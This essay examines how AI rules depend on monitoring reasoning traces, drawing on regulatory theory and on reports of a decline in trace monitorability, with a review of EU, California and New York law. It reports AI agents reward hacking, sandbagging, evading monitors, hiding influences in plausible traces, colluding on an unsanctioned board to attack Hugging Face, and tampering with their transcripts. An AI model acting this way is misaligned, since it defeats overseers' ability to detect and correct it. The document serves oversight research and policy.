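# Designing AI rules that survive the loss of a monitoring technique

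## Kinds of rule and the evidence they depend on

AI developers and governments use monitoring to keep advanced AI systems safe while they operate. Many of these systems are agents, which take a goal and carry out a long series of steps to reach it, such as running programs, searching the web or editing files, with little human involvement. A monitor checks those steps and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and ordinary use.

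Much of this monitoring relies on one kind of evidence, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that this evidence became less dependable during 2026, so a rule that relies on it could stop working while still in force. Regulators of air pollution, cars and banks have had similar trouble with their own instruments. Writing a rule that outlasts the technique behind it is partly an AI problem and partly a much older regulatory one, so discussing it requires some terms from both fields.

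### Reasoning traces and monitors

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares this working to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

Suppose a company asks such a model to repair a program that fails a test. Before editing any file, the model may write several paragraphs on what the test checks, where the fault could be and which fix to try first. If it decides to rewrite the test so that the broken program passes, the trace will often contain that plan too.

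The model uses these notes as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, explains why this happens in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems. A Transformer computes each piece of text by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones again only if the model writes them down as text and reads that text when it computes the next piece. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. People might still not understand that text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. But models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and by default they write out their reasoning much as a person would.

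A model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard tasks, and it often does so on easier tasks that it could solve without it. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a weaker basis for monitoring than necessity, because future models may have incentives to stop writing out their reasoning when they don't need to.

Overseers have a further reason to look at the trace because of how reasoning models are usually trained. Developers reward a correct final result and largely leave the trace ungraded. This puts strong pressure on the answer to look good but much less on the trace, so the trace can contain things that the answer would leave out. Korbak and colleagues cite models that exploited flaws in their training tasks and wrote phrases like "Let's hack" in their traces.

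An automated monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its trace, or both, and flags whatever looks suspicious. The overseer's system can then block the action, substitute a safer one, or send the case for closer review. A working system may have several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and a human response.

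In the case of the doctored test, a monitor that sees only actions finds an edited file and has to infer the reason, which the reasoning trace may contain in plain English. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the trace outperformed action-only monitors in practical settings.

An observable is anything an overseer can record and use as evidence of what an AI system is doing. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sorts observables into four groups: internal activations, the chain of thought, external actions, and messages between AI systems. A system's monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from all the available evidence what the system is doing, including whether it will cause harm. Faithfulness, a narrower term, is how far a trace reflects the computation that actually produced the behaviour.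 An incomplete trace is to that extent unfaithful, but it can still give a monitor enough evidence to catch much misconduct.

### One chimney, three rules

A government that wants people downwind of a coal-burning factory to breathe less of the sulphur dioxide from its chimney could write its rule in three ways.

A prescriptive rule specifies the technique, equipment or design to be used. For example, a furnace owner must fit an approved type of scrubber (a device that washes sulphur out of the smoke) and run it whenever the furnace is lit.

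An outcome-based rule specifies a result and leaves the method open. For example, a rule might limit a chimney's sulphur dioxide emissions to 100 kilograms a day. The owner could comply by fitting a scrubber, buying cleaner coal or burning less coal.

A process-based rule requires the firm to analyse its risks, plan how to reduce them, document its work and submit to review. Here the owner must find out what the chimney releases and whom it could harm, write a plan to reduce the harm, record how the plan is carried out, and let an inspector see the file.

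Pollution regulators had for decades worked mainly with prescriptive and outcome-based rules, specifying control technologies or setting emission levels, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. The standard account of how process-based rules compare with these is Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). It calls prescriptive rules technology-based, outcome-based rules performance-based, and process-based rules management-based, and distinguishes them by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Process-based rules apply at the planning stage, prescriptive rules apply while the firm is acting, and outcome-based rules apply to the results.

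Process-based rules vary a lot in how much they demand. Regulations that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry plants to identify each hazard in their production, find the points at which they can control it, set a limit for each point, and record their checks. The department can inspect each plant's plan and records and take its own samples, though a plant needs no approval before it starts. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but they don't have to follow the plan, and the public can't see it.

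Disclosure rules are harder to classify, and Coglianese and Lazer sort them by purpose. If a government wants the public to have the information for its own sake, disclosure is the goal, and any of the three kinds of rule could be used to achieve it. If the government wants managers to notice and change what their firm is doing, a duty to disclose is a basic process-based rule.

### When each kind suits

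Coglianese and Lazer point out that the choice among the three kinds of rule wouldn't matter if regulators could research, monitor and enforce at no cost, because any of them, written with perfect knowledge, would work. Their account addresses the case where these activities cost money and the firm usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm. The choice then depends mostly on two conditions.

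The first is whether the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost, as an outcome-based rule requires. The regulator may measure it indirectly, through a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the result. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a regulator who knows how much fuel a plant burned can work out its carbon dioxide emissions without putting a detector in the chimney.

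The second is whether the regulated firms are alike and their technology stays fairly stable over time. If so, a regulator can study the industry once, pick a good technique and require it of every firm. If the firms differ, the required technique will be wrong for some of them, and if their technology changes quickly, it will soon be out of date.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
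|---|---|---|
| Regulator can measure the result | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Outcome-based |
| Regulator cannot measure the result | Prescriptive | Process-based |

Coglianese and Lazer expect the outcome-based rule in the top left cell to be cheaper in general, because firms can look for the least costly method. In the bottom right cell, which is the difficult one, they find a strong theoretical case for process-based rules, but only if the regulator makes sure that firms take the public goal seriously when they plan and then do what they planned. Otherwise firms are unlikely to carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public. The table describes tendencies, and they allow that good management may sometimes work better than the available technology even in a uniform industry.

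Coglianese and Lazer's second condition accounts for change over time, but their first treats the regulator's ability to measure the result as fixed. A regulator who can measure something this year may be unable to next year, and the problem then moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one while the old rule remains in force.

### The duty and the evidence

A rule imposes a duty on a firm, and somebody has to be able to tell whether the firm has met it. The same duty can be checked with different kinds of evidence. If a factory must release no more than 100 kilograms of sulphur dioxide a day, an inspector might use a meter in the chimney, or might calculate the emissions from the factory's coal receipts and the sulphur content of the coal. These two kinds of evidence could go wrong in quite different ways.

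Outcome-based, prescriptive and process-based rules can all depend on the same measurement. Suppose an inspector has one meter in the chimney and little other evidence. Under the outcome-based rule, the inspector compares the meter's reading with the limit. Under the prescriptive rule, the inspector can see that the scrubber exists, but visits only twice a year and takes a low reading as proof that it was running on the other days. Under the process-based rule, the owner uses the meter's readings to estimate the harm, set an alarm and fill in the records. If the meter breaks, the inspector loses the evidence for all three rules at once, even though the owner's duties have not changed.

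Food safety plans have the same weak point. A plant may analyse a dozen hazards and then control the worst of them at a single cooking step, with a minimum temperature as the limit. That control depends on an accurate thermometer, however thorough the rest of the plan is.

Different kinds of AI rule can depend on the same evidence. One rule might tell developers to keep reasoning traces readable and run a monitor over them. Another might forbid any outcome in which an agent sabotages its developer's research, but leave the means of prevention open. A third might ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. All three depend on the traces if the evidence offered under each is that a monitor read them and found nothing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)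 describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases. OpenAI adds that monitorability can also come from actions or activations, so a safety case that relies on it need not depend entirely on traces.

Some rules make producing evidence the duty itself. For example, a rule may require a firm to install a particular meter and keep it running. The firm can comply fully with such a rule even if the readings are useless.

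### Disappearance and silent failure

Disappearance is the loss of an observable in a way everyone can see, because nothing produces it any longer. Reasoning traces would disappear if developers switched to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers and writes none of it as text. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for its study and reports disagreement over whether such designs will take over. If they do, overseers will know that they have lost one of their strongest sources of evidence.

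Silent failure occurs when an observable is still produced but has lost its value as evidence. For example, a smoke alarm's sensor may die while its green light stays on. The family then hears nothing whether or not there is a fire, so they can no longer treat silence as evidence that nothing is burning.

American meat inspection had a similar problem. As the law required, government inspectors continuously looked at and smelled carcasses in the plants. But new processing methods and higher public expectations raised concern about contamination by microbes, which, as Coglianese and Lazer note, such "poke and sniff" inspection can hardly detect. The parallel with the dead sensor is loose, because the inspectors could smell as well as before and the concern had shifted to something they could not smell. Still, a carcass could pass an inspection that fully satisfied the law and carry the hazard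 people now feared, and the 1996 regulations were a response to this.

A reasoning trace fails silently when it still looks like an honest record of the model's reasoning but the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues describe how a model may do the incriminating reasoning in its activations and write only harmless-looking text. They warn that monitors reading this text can create a "false sense of safety". Some of these failures may already be going unnoticed because, as UK AISI points out, developers do not routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends.

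Someone drafting a rule can prepare for the loss of an observable with three kinds of provision. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that changes what the rule requires once it is met, such as the chimney meter giving no reading for 24 hours. A fallback is the measure or method used when the usual one is lost, such as the calculation from coal receipts. A default is the treatment that applies while adequate monitoring is missing, which could range from shutting down the furnace to letting it run as before.

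It is easy to write a rule's trigger for when a trace disappears, because the rule can respond to a definite fact. The record is blank and the date is known, so the owner and the inspector can agree on what happened even if they dispute what should follow. The damage may still be severe, since inspectors can't catch anyone with a missing trace but can still catch a careless agent with a degraded one.

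When the failure is silent, there is no such fact. The meter drifts a little each month while the file stays full of good readings. The owner has little reason to question passing results, and the inspector, seeing a complete file, has no grounds to ask about them. The rule may include a sensibly drafted fallback and default, but neither will take effect. When someone does discover the fault, it's often unclear when it began, so years of older readings come into doubt as well.

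To tell whether a meter has drifted, an inspector needs evidence from outside the meter, such as a monthly test with gas of known strength. The trigger can then refer to the test result. Reasoning traces have no equally reliable reference because nobody has an independent record of a model's actual reasoning, so researchers use proxies. OpenAI studied two: how well a model solves problems without a trace, and how far it can control what it writes in one. A model that improves on either could leave more out of its traces, even if they look the same as before. OpenAI calls these proxies imperfect, so a trigger that relied on them could fire too late, or while the traces were still sound.

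## How well reasoning traces still work as evidence

Reasoning traces became good evidence because models need them as working memory on hard tasks, and training that mostly rewards the final result gives models no direct reason to disguise them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes monitoring traces as the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. He writes that traces can expose the extra capability that comes from written reasoning, but that a bad tendency that needs no written reasoning may never appear in them.

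OpenAI designed its first reasoning product, o1-preview, to hide traces from users, mainly so that there would be less pressure to make them presentable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one language model could detect reward hacking by reading the traces of another, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its objective instead of doing the task. Reading traces could work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. This matters because overseers of the most capable systems may have only weaker models to use as monitors.

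### The 2025 warning

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues published the first joint statement on this evidence by researchers from competing developers. They recommended investing in it and warned in the same paper that it could be lost in several ways:

- Developers might scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until traces drift away from readable English.
- They might grade the trace directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive.
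- They might put pressure on it indirectly, since the same network writes both the trace and the answer, and training the answer to look good can change the trace too.
- They might adopt architectures that reason without text.

All of these changes except a full switch to latent reasoning would still leave a written trace, but it would reveal less, so an overseer could miss the change.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and weigh those results when deciding what to train and release. They thought a developer might reasonably accept slightly less monitorable traces in return for a large gain in alignment. They also left open whether causing the most serious harms requires difficult reasoning. An agent with routine access to something important might do great damage in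 a step it doesn't need to reason through in writing.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning traces were substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models.

Some of the evidence comes from the test suite in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Researchers give Astra a task and then put a question about its conduct to another model, which acts as the monitor. In some tests, the researchers insert something into the task, such as a hint, and the monitor must judge whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps Astra took. In a third group, the monitor must predict something the researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats.

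The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every true case but scores zero, because it clears no innocent ones.

OpenAI compared how well monitors worked on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the reasoning trace did worse on Astra at most trace lengths, while monitors that read only actions and outputs did better. Monitors with access to everything, the setup OpenAI uses in its working system, did worse on Astra overall.

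Most of the loss in the trace-only tests came from Astra writing shorter traces, some empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, much of the gap disappeared. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In those tests, the inserted information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason in its trace that looked independent of that information.

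Any inspector with access to the files can count empty traces, but a plausible reason that omits the real influence looks like any other reason. OpenAI could detect the omission because its researchers had inserted the influence themselves.

OpenAI also measured controllability, or how far a model can shape its trace on request. The test suite has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write it only in lowercase. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI had published a paper titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* as recently as March 2026.

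Astra could also do much more without a reasoning trace. Tests by UK AISI suggested a roughly tenfold increase in its time horizon without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the institute's caution that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, so the figure may be too high.

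In further tests, OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it got sabotage past monitors that saw only its traces much more often than Sol. But a sensitive monitor built for the sabotage test, with access to both traces and actions, caught nearly all of it. OpenAI's working system sometimes failed to give sabotage the top priority level, which alerts the security team.

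Results like these show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that they are little evidence of how often it would try. But OpenAI did observe some cases in which merely knowing about the monitor led Astra to try to evade it, which OpenAI had not seen in Sol.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Around the time of the release, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model process the same text several times before it writes the next piece, so more reasoning can happen without leaving text behind. In a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Pachocki replied within hours of the report that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greenblatt and Pachocki had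 both signed the 2025 warning, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the argument as one among the warning's co-authors.

Pachocki's reply ruled out the most alarming interpretation. Astra still writes traces, and OpenAI's tests suggest it still needs them for complex reasoning. Some early critics welcomed the correction but still worried that OpenAI or a competitor would push the technique further.

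The cause of the decline is still disputed. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the trace. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without a trace. Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability fully explains the decline, because the drop is larger than the earlier trend would predict. Reinforcement learning had reduced controllability in the March research, but in Astra controllability grew as that training went on. Accidental pressure on the trace is another possible cause. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that it graded traces by mistake while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability in them but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

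OpenAI's explanation, that traces become less informative simply because models become more capable, is the more worrying one. A developer can reverse a design choice or fix a training error, but if OpenAI is right, every developer will face the same problem. In that case, Mowshowitz thinks trace monitoring would be unlikely to last another year without active work to improve it. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, and for now would have to rely on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

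### Why the decline may continue

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on traces less and less. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the text they don't. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

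In November OpenAI studied what drives the last two of these changes, looking at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. It used its two proxies, which are what a model can do without a reasoning trace and how well it can control one.

For pretraining, the key quantity was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI found that lower perplexity improved models' ability to reason without writing a trace, as did some changes to architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and reasoning without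 a written trace.

Developers want pretraining to lower perplexity. A company could therefore weaken its monitoring just by building a better model, without deciding to give up readable traces.

The proxies are imperfect because neither measures how much misconduct a monitor catches. A model that can control its trace when told to may never do so otherwise, and one that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. OpenAI concludes from both proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. The direct tests on Astra also suggest this, but they compare only a few models from one company.

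The UK government's institute had reached a similar conclusion before Astra's release, from a wider range of evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) combined the institute's 25 interviews with a literature review and original analysis. It examined five sources of evidence for overseers: a model's behaviour, its reasoning traces, its internal activations and circuits, the way it stores memories, and training that makes it more honest about itself. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. For example, models might recognise tests and behave differently in them, or store memories in a form that people can't read.

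A rule cannot simply replace reasoning traces with another source of evidence. Taylor and colleagues consider traces the most informative signal available today. They describe monitoring actions as a minimum safeguard, useful when a harmful act plainly looks harmful but insufficient by itself. Developers have begun to use simple probes of internal activations in some products, but more advanced methods are not ready for broad safety-critical use. Training models to confess misconduct is mostly at an early stage, and nobody knows whether honesty learned in training will carry over to real use.

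These are expert judgements about what is likely, and the report treats each route to degradation as uncertain. Taylor and colleagues have since found, in their December tests of unreleased models, that some of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening faster than the institute had predicted.

### What traces contributed to the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.

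Computer logs can establish that an agent entered a system, but they are much weaker evidence of what it was trying to do. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said that the team had relied heavily on reasoning traces and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined its work. Another researcher, Alex Mallen, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered even half of what they did without the traces. Mowshowitz quotes both.

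Traces also helped because the agents had interfered with their transcripts, including the record of their actions, so investigators needed another record to compare them with. Greenblatt thought that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could have constructed a false account of events much more easily.

Nobody repeated the investigation without traces, so "half" is an impression, and both researchers were reacting to the first reports about Astra's architecture. Still, the case they describe is real, and traces helped explain an attack by hundreds of agents. The case also shows that reading traces after an attack differs from using them to block an action as it happens. An investigator has more time, and one agent that writes its plan openly may reveal what many others were doing.

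### Evidence that the loss is partial or reversible

In May, UK AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time. Several Astra results also support continuing to use traces as evidence. Longer traces remained fairly informative, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The company infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning.

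Mowshowitz thinks this inference goes too far. A conspirator who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times and prices, as long as he leaves out the plot. In the same way, a model could write down the innocent parts of a harmful task and do only the incriminating part silently. The limit would depend on how much of the task looks suspicious when written down, and OpenAI's tests provide less evidence about that.

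OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol, so monitors should have less to catch. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags could mean either better conduct or weaker detection. As Mowshowitz points out, some of OpenAI's other evidence of alignment comes from reading traces, so that evidence also weakens as the traces become less reliable. Tests that check Astra's behaviour directly don't have this problem.

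The most hopeful result is that training may restore some of what has been lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

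H stands for uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after an observer reads the trace. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests. Without the trace, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will refuse a given request. The trace carries that whole bit if it always reveals whether the model will refuse, and it carries no information if it never helps the observer predict this.

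The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misconduct, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. One model's traces had become less monitorable through compression, another's through training that taught it to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and the third's through fine-tuning on artificial documents. In models with undamaged traces, the method made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. By contrast, OpenAI found that asking Astra to be more monitorable did not seem to work.

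The results support trying to repair traces before abandoning them. But a trace can predict an answer perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it. When Astra answered health questions, a convincing independent reason in the trace could have let a reader predict the exact answer while leaving out the influence that OpenAI had inserted. The method also rewards the trace directly, which OpenAI tries to avoid in its own reinforcement learning. It would need testing on frontier models, followed by further training of the kind that made Astra's traces more controllable.

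### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

The health questions also show that faithfulness and monitorability can diverge. When the questions included a patient's opinion, Astra's traces were less informative than Sol's about what had influenced the answer. But Astra's final answers acknowledged that influence more often, which OpenAI counted as a clear improvement for monitors that read only actions and outputs. A test of only the traces or only the final answers would have missed one of these differences.

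Faithfulness and monitorability need different experiments. To test faithfulness, a researcher can alter part of a trace and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the written reasoning may have had little to do with the result. To test monitorability, the researcher can set up tasks in which an agent misbehaves and count how often a monitor notices. A trace may pass the first test and fail the second if the words that affect the answer are too vague for the monitor to recognise as misconduct.

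Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 against using faithfulness tests in place of monitorability tests. Most faithfulness tests used simple questions and answers, which are very different from the tasks agents perform. They also did not distinguish models that need to write out their reasoning from models that only tend to, so a good result might not hold for the next model.

Even with a direct test of monitorability, a regulator still has to judge whether a monitor is adequate for its use. One that raises many false alarms may be adequate if the developer can easily discard a suspicious action and have the agent try again, while a more accurate monitor may be inadequate against an agent that is trying to evade it. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggested testing monitors against a team that tries to defeat them, but they left open how much monitorability any particular use requires.

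## What current AI rules would lose without readable traces

The European Union's main guidance for developers of advanced AI mentions reasoning traces in five places. California's and New York's laws impose duties on developers without mentioning traces. But a law can still depend on traces if developers read them to comply. So each clause needs to be checked for what it would still require if traces disappeared, and what it would still achieve if they became unreliable without anyone noticing.

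### Where the EU Code mentions traces

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large cyberattacks and humans losing control of a model. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 Code of Practice, provides it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act.

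Most of the chapter is process-based. A developer writes a Framework, which is its general plan for managing risk, and then a Model Report for each model explaining why that model's risks are acceptable. Both go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers. The public may see only summaries, and CSET criticises how rarely the chapter requires even those.

Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, along with the chains of thought of each "if available". A developer that switched to latent reasoning would have no chains of thought to share. It would not be in breach, because the chapter does not require developers to produce them. Evaluators would still have access to the models.

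If models still produced traces but left out important information, evaluators would receive everything Measure 3.5 entitles them to. They could still detect the omissions by planting hints in tasks, as OpenAI did with Astra. The measure makes such tests possible but doesn't require them.

A developer can also avoid this duty for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, and its safety mitigations must have no known difference that could materially increase the risk. A model with less informative traces might fail the second condition, but only if the developer knew about the difference. If the developer didn't know, the model could keep the exemption, and the outsiders best placed to notice the problem would have no right of access.

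Measure 5.1 requires appropriate mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them. Two of its examples are removing training data that could make traces unfaithful and using emerging methods to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. Developers don't have to use either, so the requirement would still apply if both were lost, but it would be harder to meet. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the other sources of evidence and found none ready to replace traces.

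The chapter also allows developers to use traces to show that their other tests are sound. Its glossary defines internal validity, roughly, as a test giving accurate results in the setting where the developer ran it. Developers can demonstrate this with traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings". If a model fails a hacking test, for example, its trace may help to show that it tried and could not do the task, rather than failing on purpose. But if the model did fail on purpose and the trace leaves out that decision, the developer will underestimate what the model can do, and the error will enter a risk assessment that does not appear to rely on traces.

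The last mention is in Appendix 3.4, which says evaluation teams should have access to chains of thought where appropriate. It also lists model activations, so evaluators who lost the traces could still ask for those.

### What the Code requires when a safeguard weakens

A developer must state in the Model Report why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer writes these conditions itself. It could state that the justification lapses if its monitor catches less than 80% of the misconduct in a scheduled test, or if traces stop being informative, though the second condition could hold for months without anyone knowing.

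Measure 7.5 comes closest to the problem Astra raised. It requires the Model Report to include information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in risk. One example is information about whether mitigations work, such as a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans".

But legibility is narrower than monitorability. Anyone who opens a model's traces can see if they have turned into garbled shorthand, but Astra's traces were still legible when it gave a plausible reason that left out the planted information. The measure's general wording is broad enough to cover such a case, but a developer that checked only for the example would miss it.

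The chapter gives this information priority. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the developer promptly sends an interim report with the content that Measures 7.2 and 7.5 require.

Model Reports must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Constantin points out that inputs and outputs are what remains when reasoning is no longer written as text. Measure 7.3 is somewhat broader, because the samples can include trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work, which may contain reasoning traces. The AI Office can also ask for many more samples.

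Still, five samples are too few to reveal a rare fault. If one trace in a hundred omits the real reason for an answer, there is only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that five random traces will include such a case. Even then, a reader would probably not recognise it, because the stated reason would look like any other.

Measures 1.3 and 7.6 require a developer to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the document is no longer adequate, for example because a mitigation has become materially less effective. The developer would clearly have such grounds if traces disappeared. But if traces failed without anyone noticing, it would need some other reason for doubt, and traces are one of the main places it would look for one.

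Fixed review dates help here because they apply whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Developers must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months. For their most capable models, they must also update the Model Report every six months, using a new risk assessment. They can skip the six-monthly update in some cases, such as when the model has not changed or when they will release a more capable one within a month.

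Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test how well their mitigations work, so a scheduled assessment could catch a silent failure. The more the case for safety depends on a particular mitigation, the more thorough the tests must be. Developers must consider whether the mitigation works as planned, whether anything has circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. In effect, a developer that relies on trace monitoring must test monitorability, although that word does not appear in the chapter.

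Under Measure 4.2, a developer whose tests go badly may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add mitigations and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall the model. The weakness is that developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. However, CSET thinks it important that they must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the criteria when a release is due.

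### Replacing traces under the EU Code

Under Recital 6 of the European Commission's chapter, if developers can demonstrate equal or better safety through alternative methods that are more efficient, those methods merit consideration for wider adoption. Recitals guide the interpretation of the Code but impose no duties. This one is also a poor fit for the loss of traces, because a substitute could easily be less efficient than reading text that the model already produces. It also doesn't explain how a developer would demonstrate that another method is as good.

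The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft are stricter. Under Measure 6.2, a developer that departs from a listed security measure must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the change in its Model Report. The appendix states each objective separately from the technique for achieving it. For example, preventing unauthorised network access is an objective, and multi-factor authentication is a technique. Measure 5.1 doesn't pair techniques with objectives in this way, so a developer that gave up trace monitoring would have no stated objective to compare a replacement against.

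According to Recital 1, developers will often need to use at least the state of the art. If traces become less informative across the industry, the best available monitoring may also get worse, and a developer could then meet this standard with weaker monitoring than it had a year earlier. The separate requirement that risks be acceptable would not weaken in the same way.

### California and New York

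California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address the use of models inside the company, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, but the law lets the developer choose those mechanisms.

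*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. The approach avoids writing a technique into the statute, but a developer can still bind itself to one through its framework. If the framework promises to monitor the traces of every agent that works on the company's own research, that promise works like a prescriptive rule, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework.

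If the traces disappeared, the developer could no longer keep this promise and would have to change the framework and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the traces stopped being useful without anyone noticing, the developer could still technically keep the promise by running the same monitor over them.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of incident is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, when this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

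Deception can be hard to establish from actions alone. Suppose an agent deletes a log file. If its trace contains a plan to hide an earlier action, the developer has good evidence of deception. If the trace is empty or mentions only a need for disk space, there are several possible explanations for the deletion. The reporting duty would be the same in all three cases, but in the last two the 15-day reporting period might never begin.

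New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text copies much of SB 53, including the definition of an incident involving deception, and does not mention reasoning traces (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

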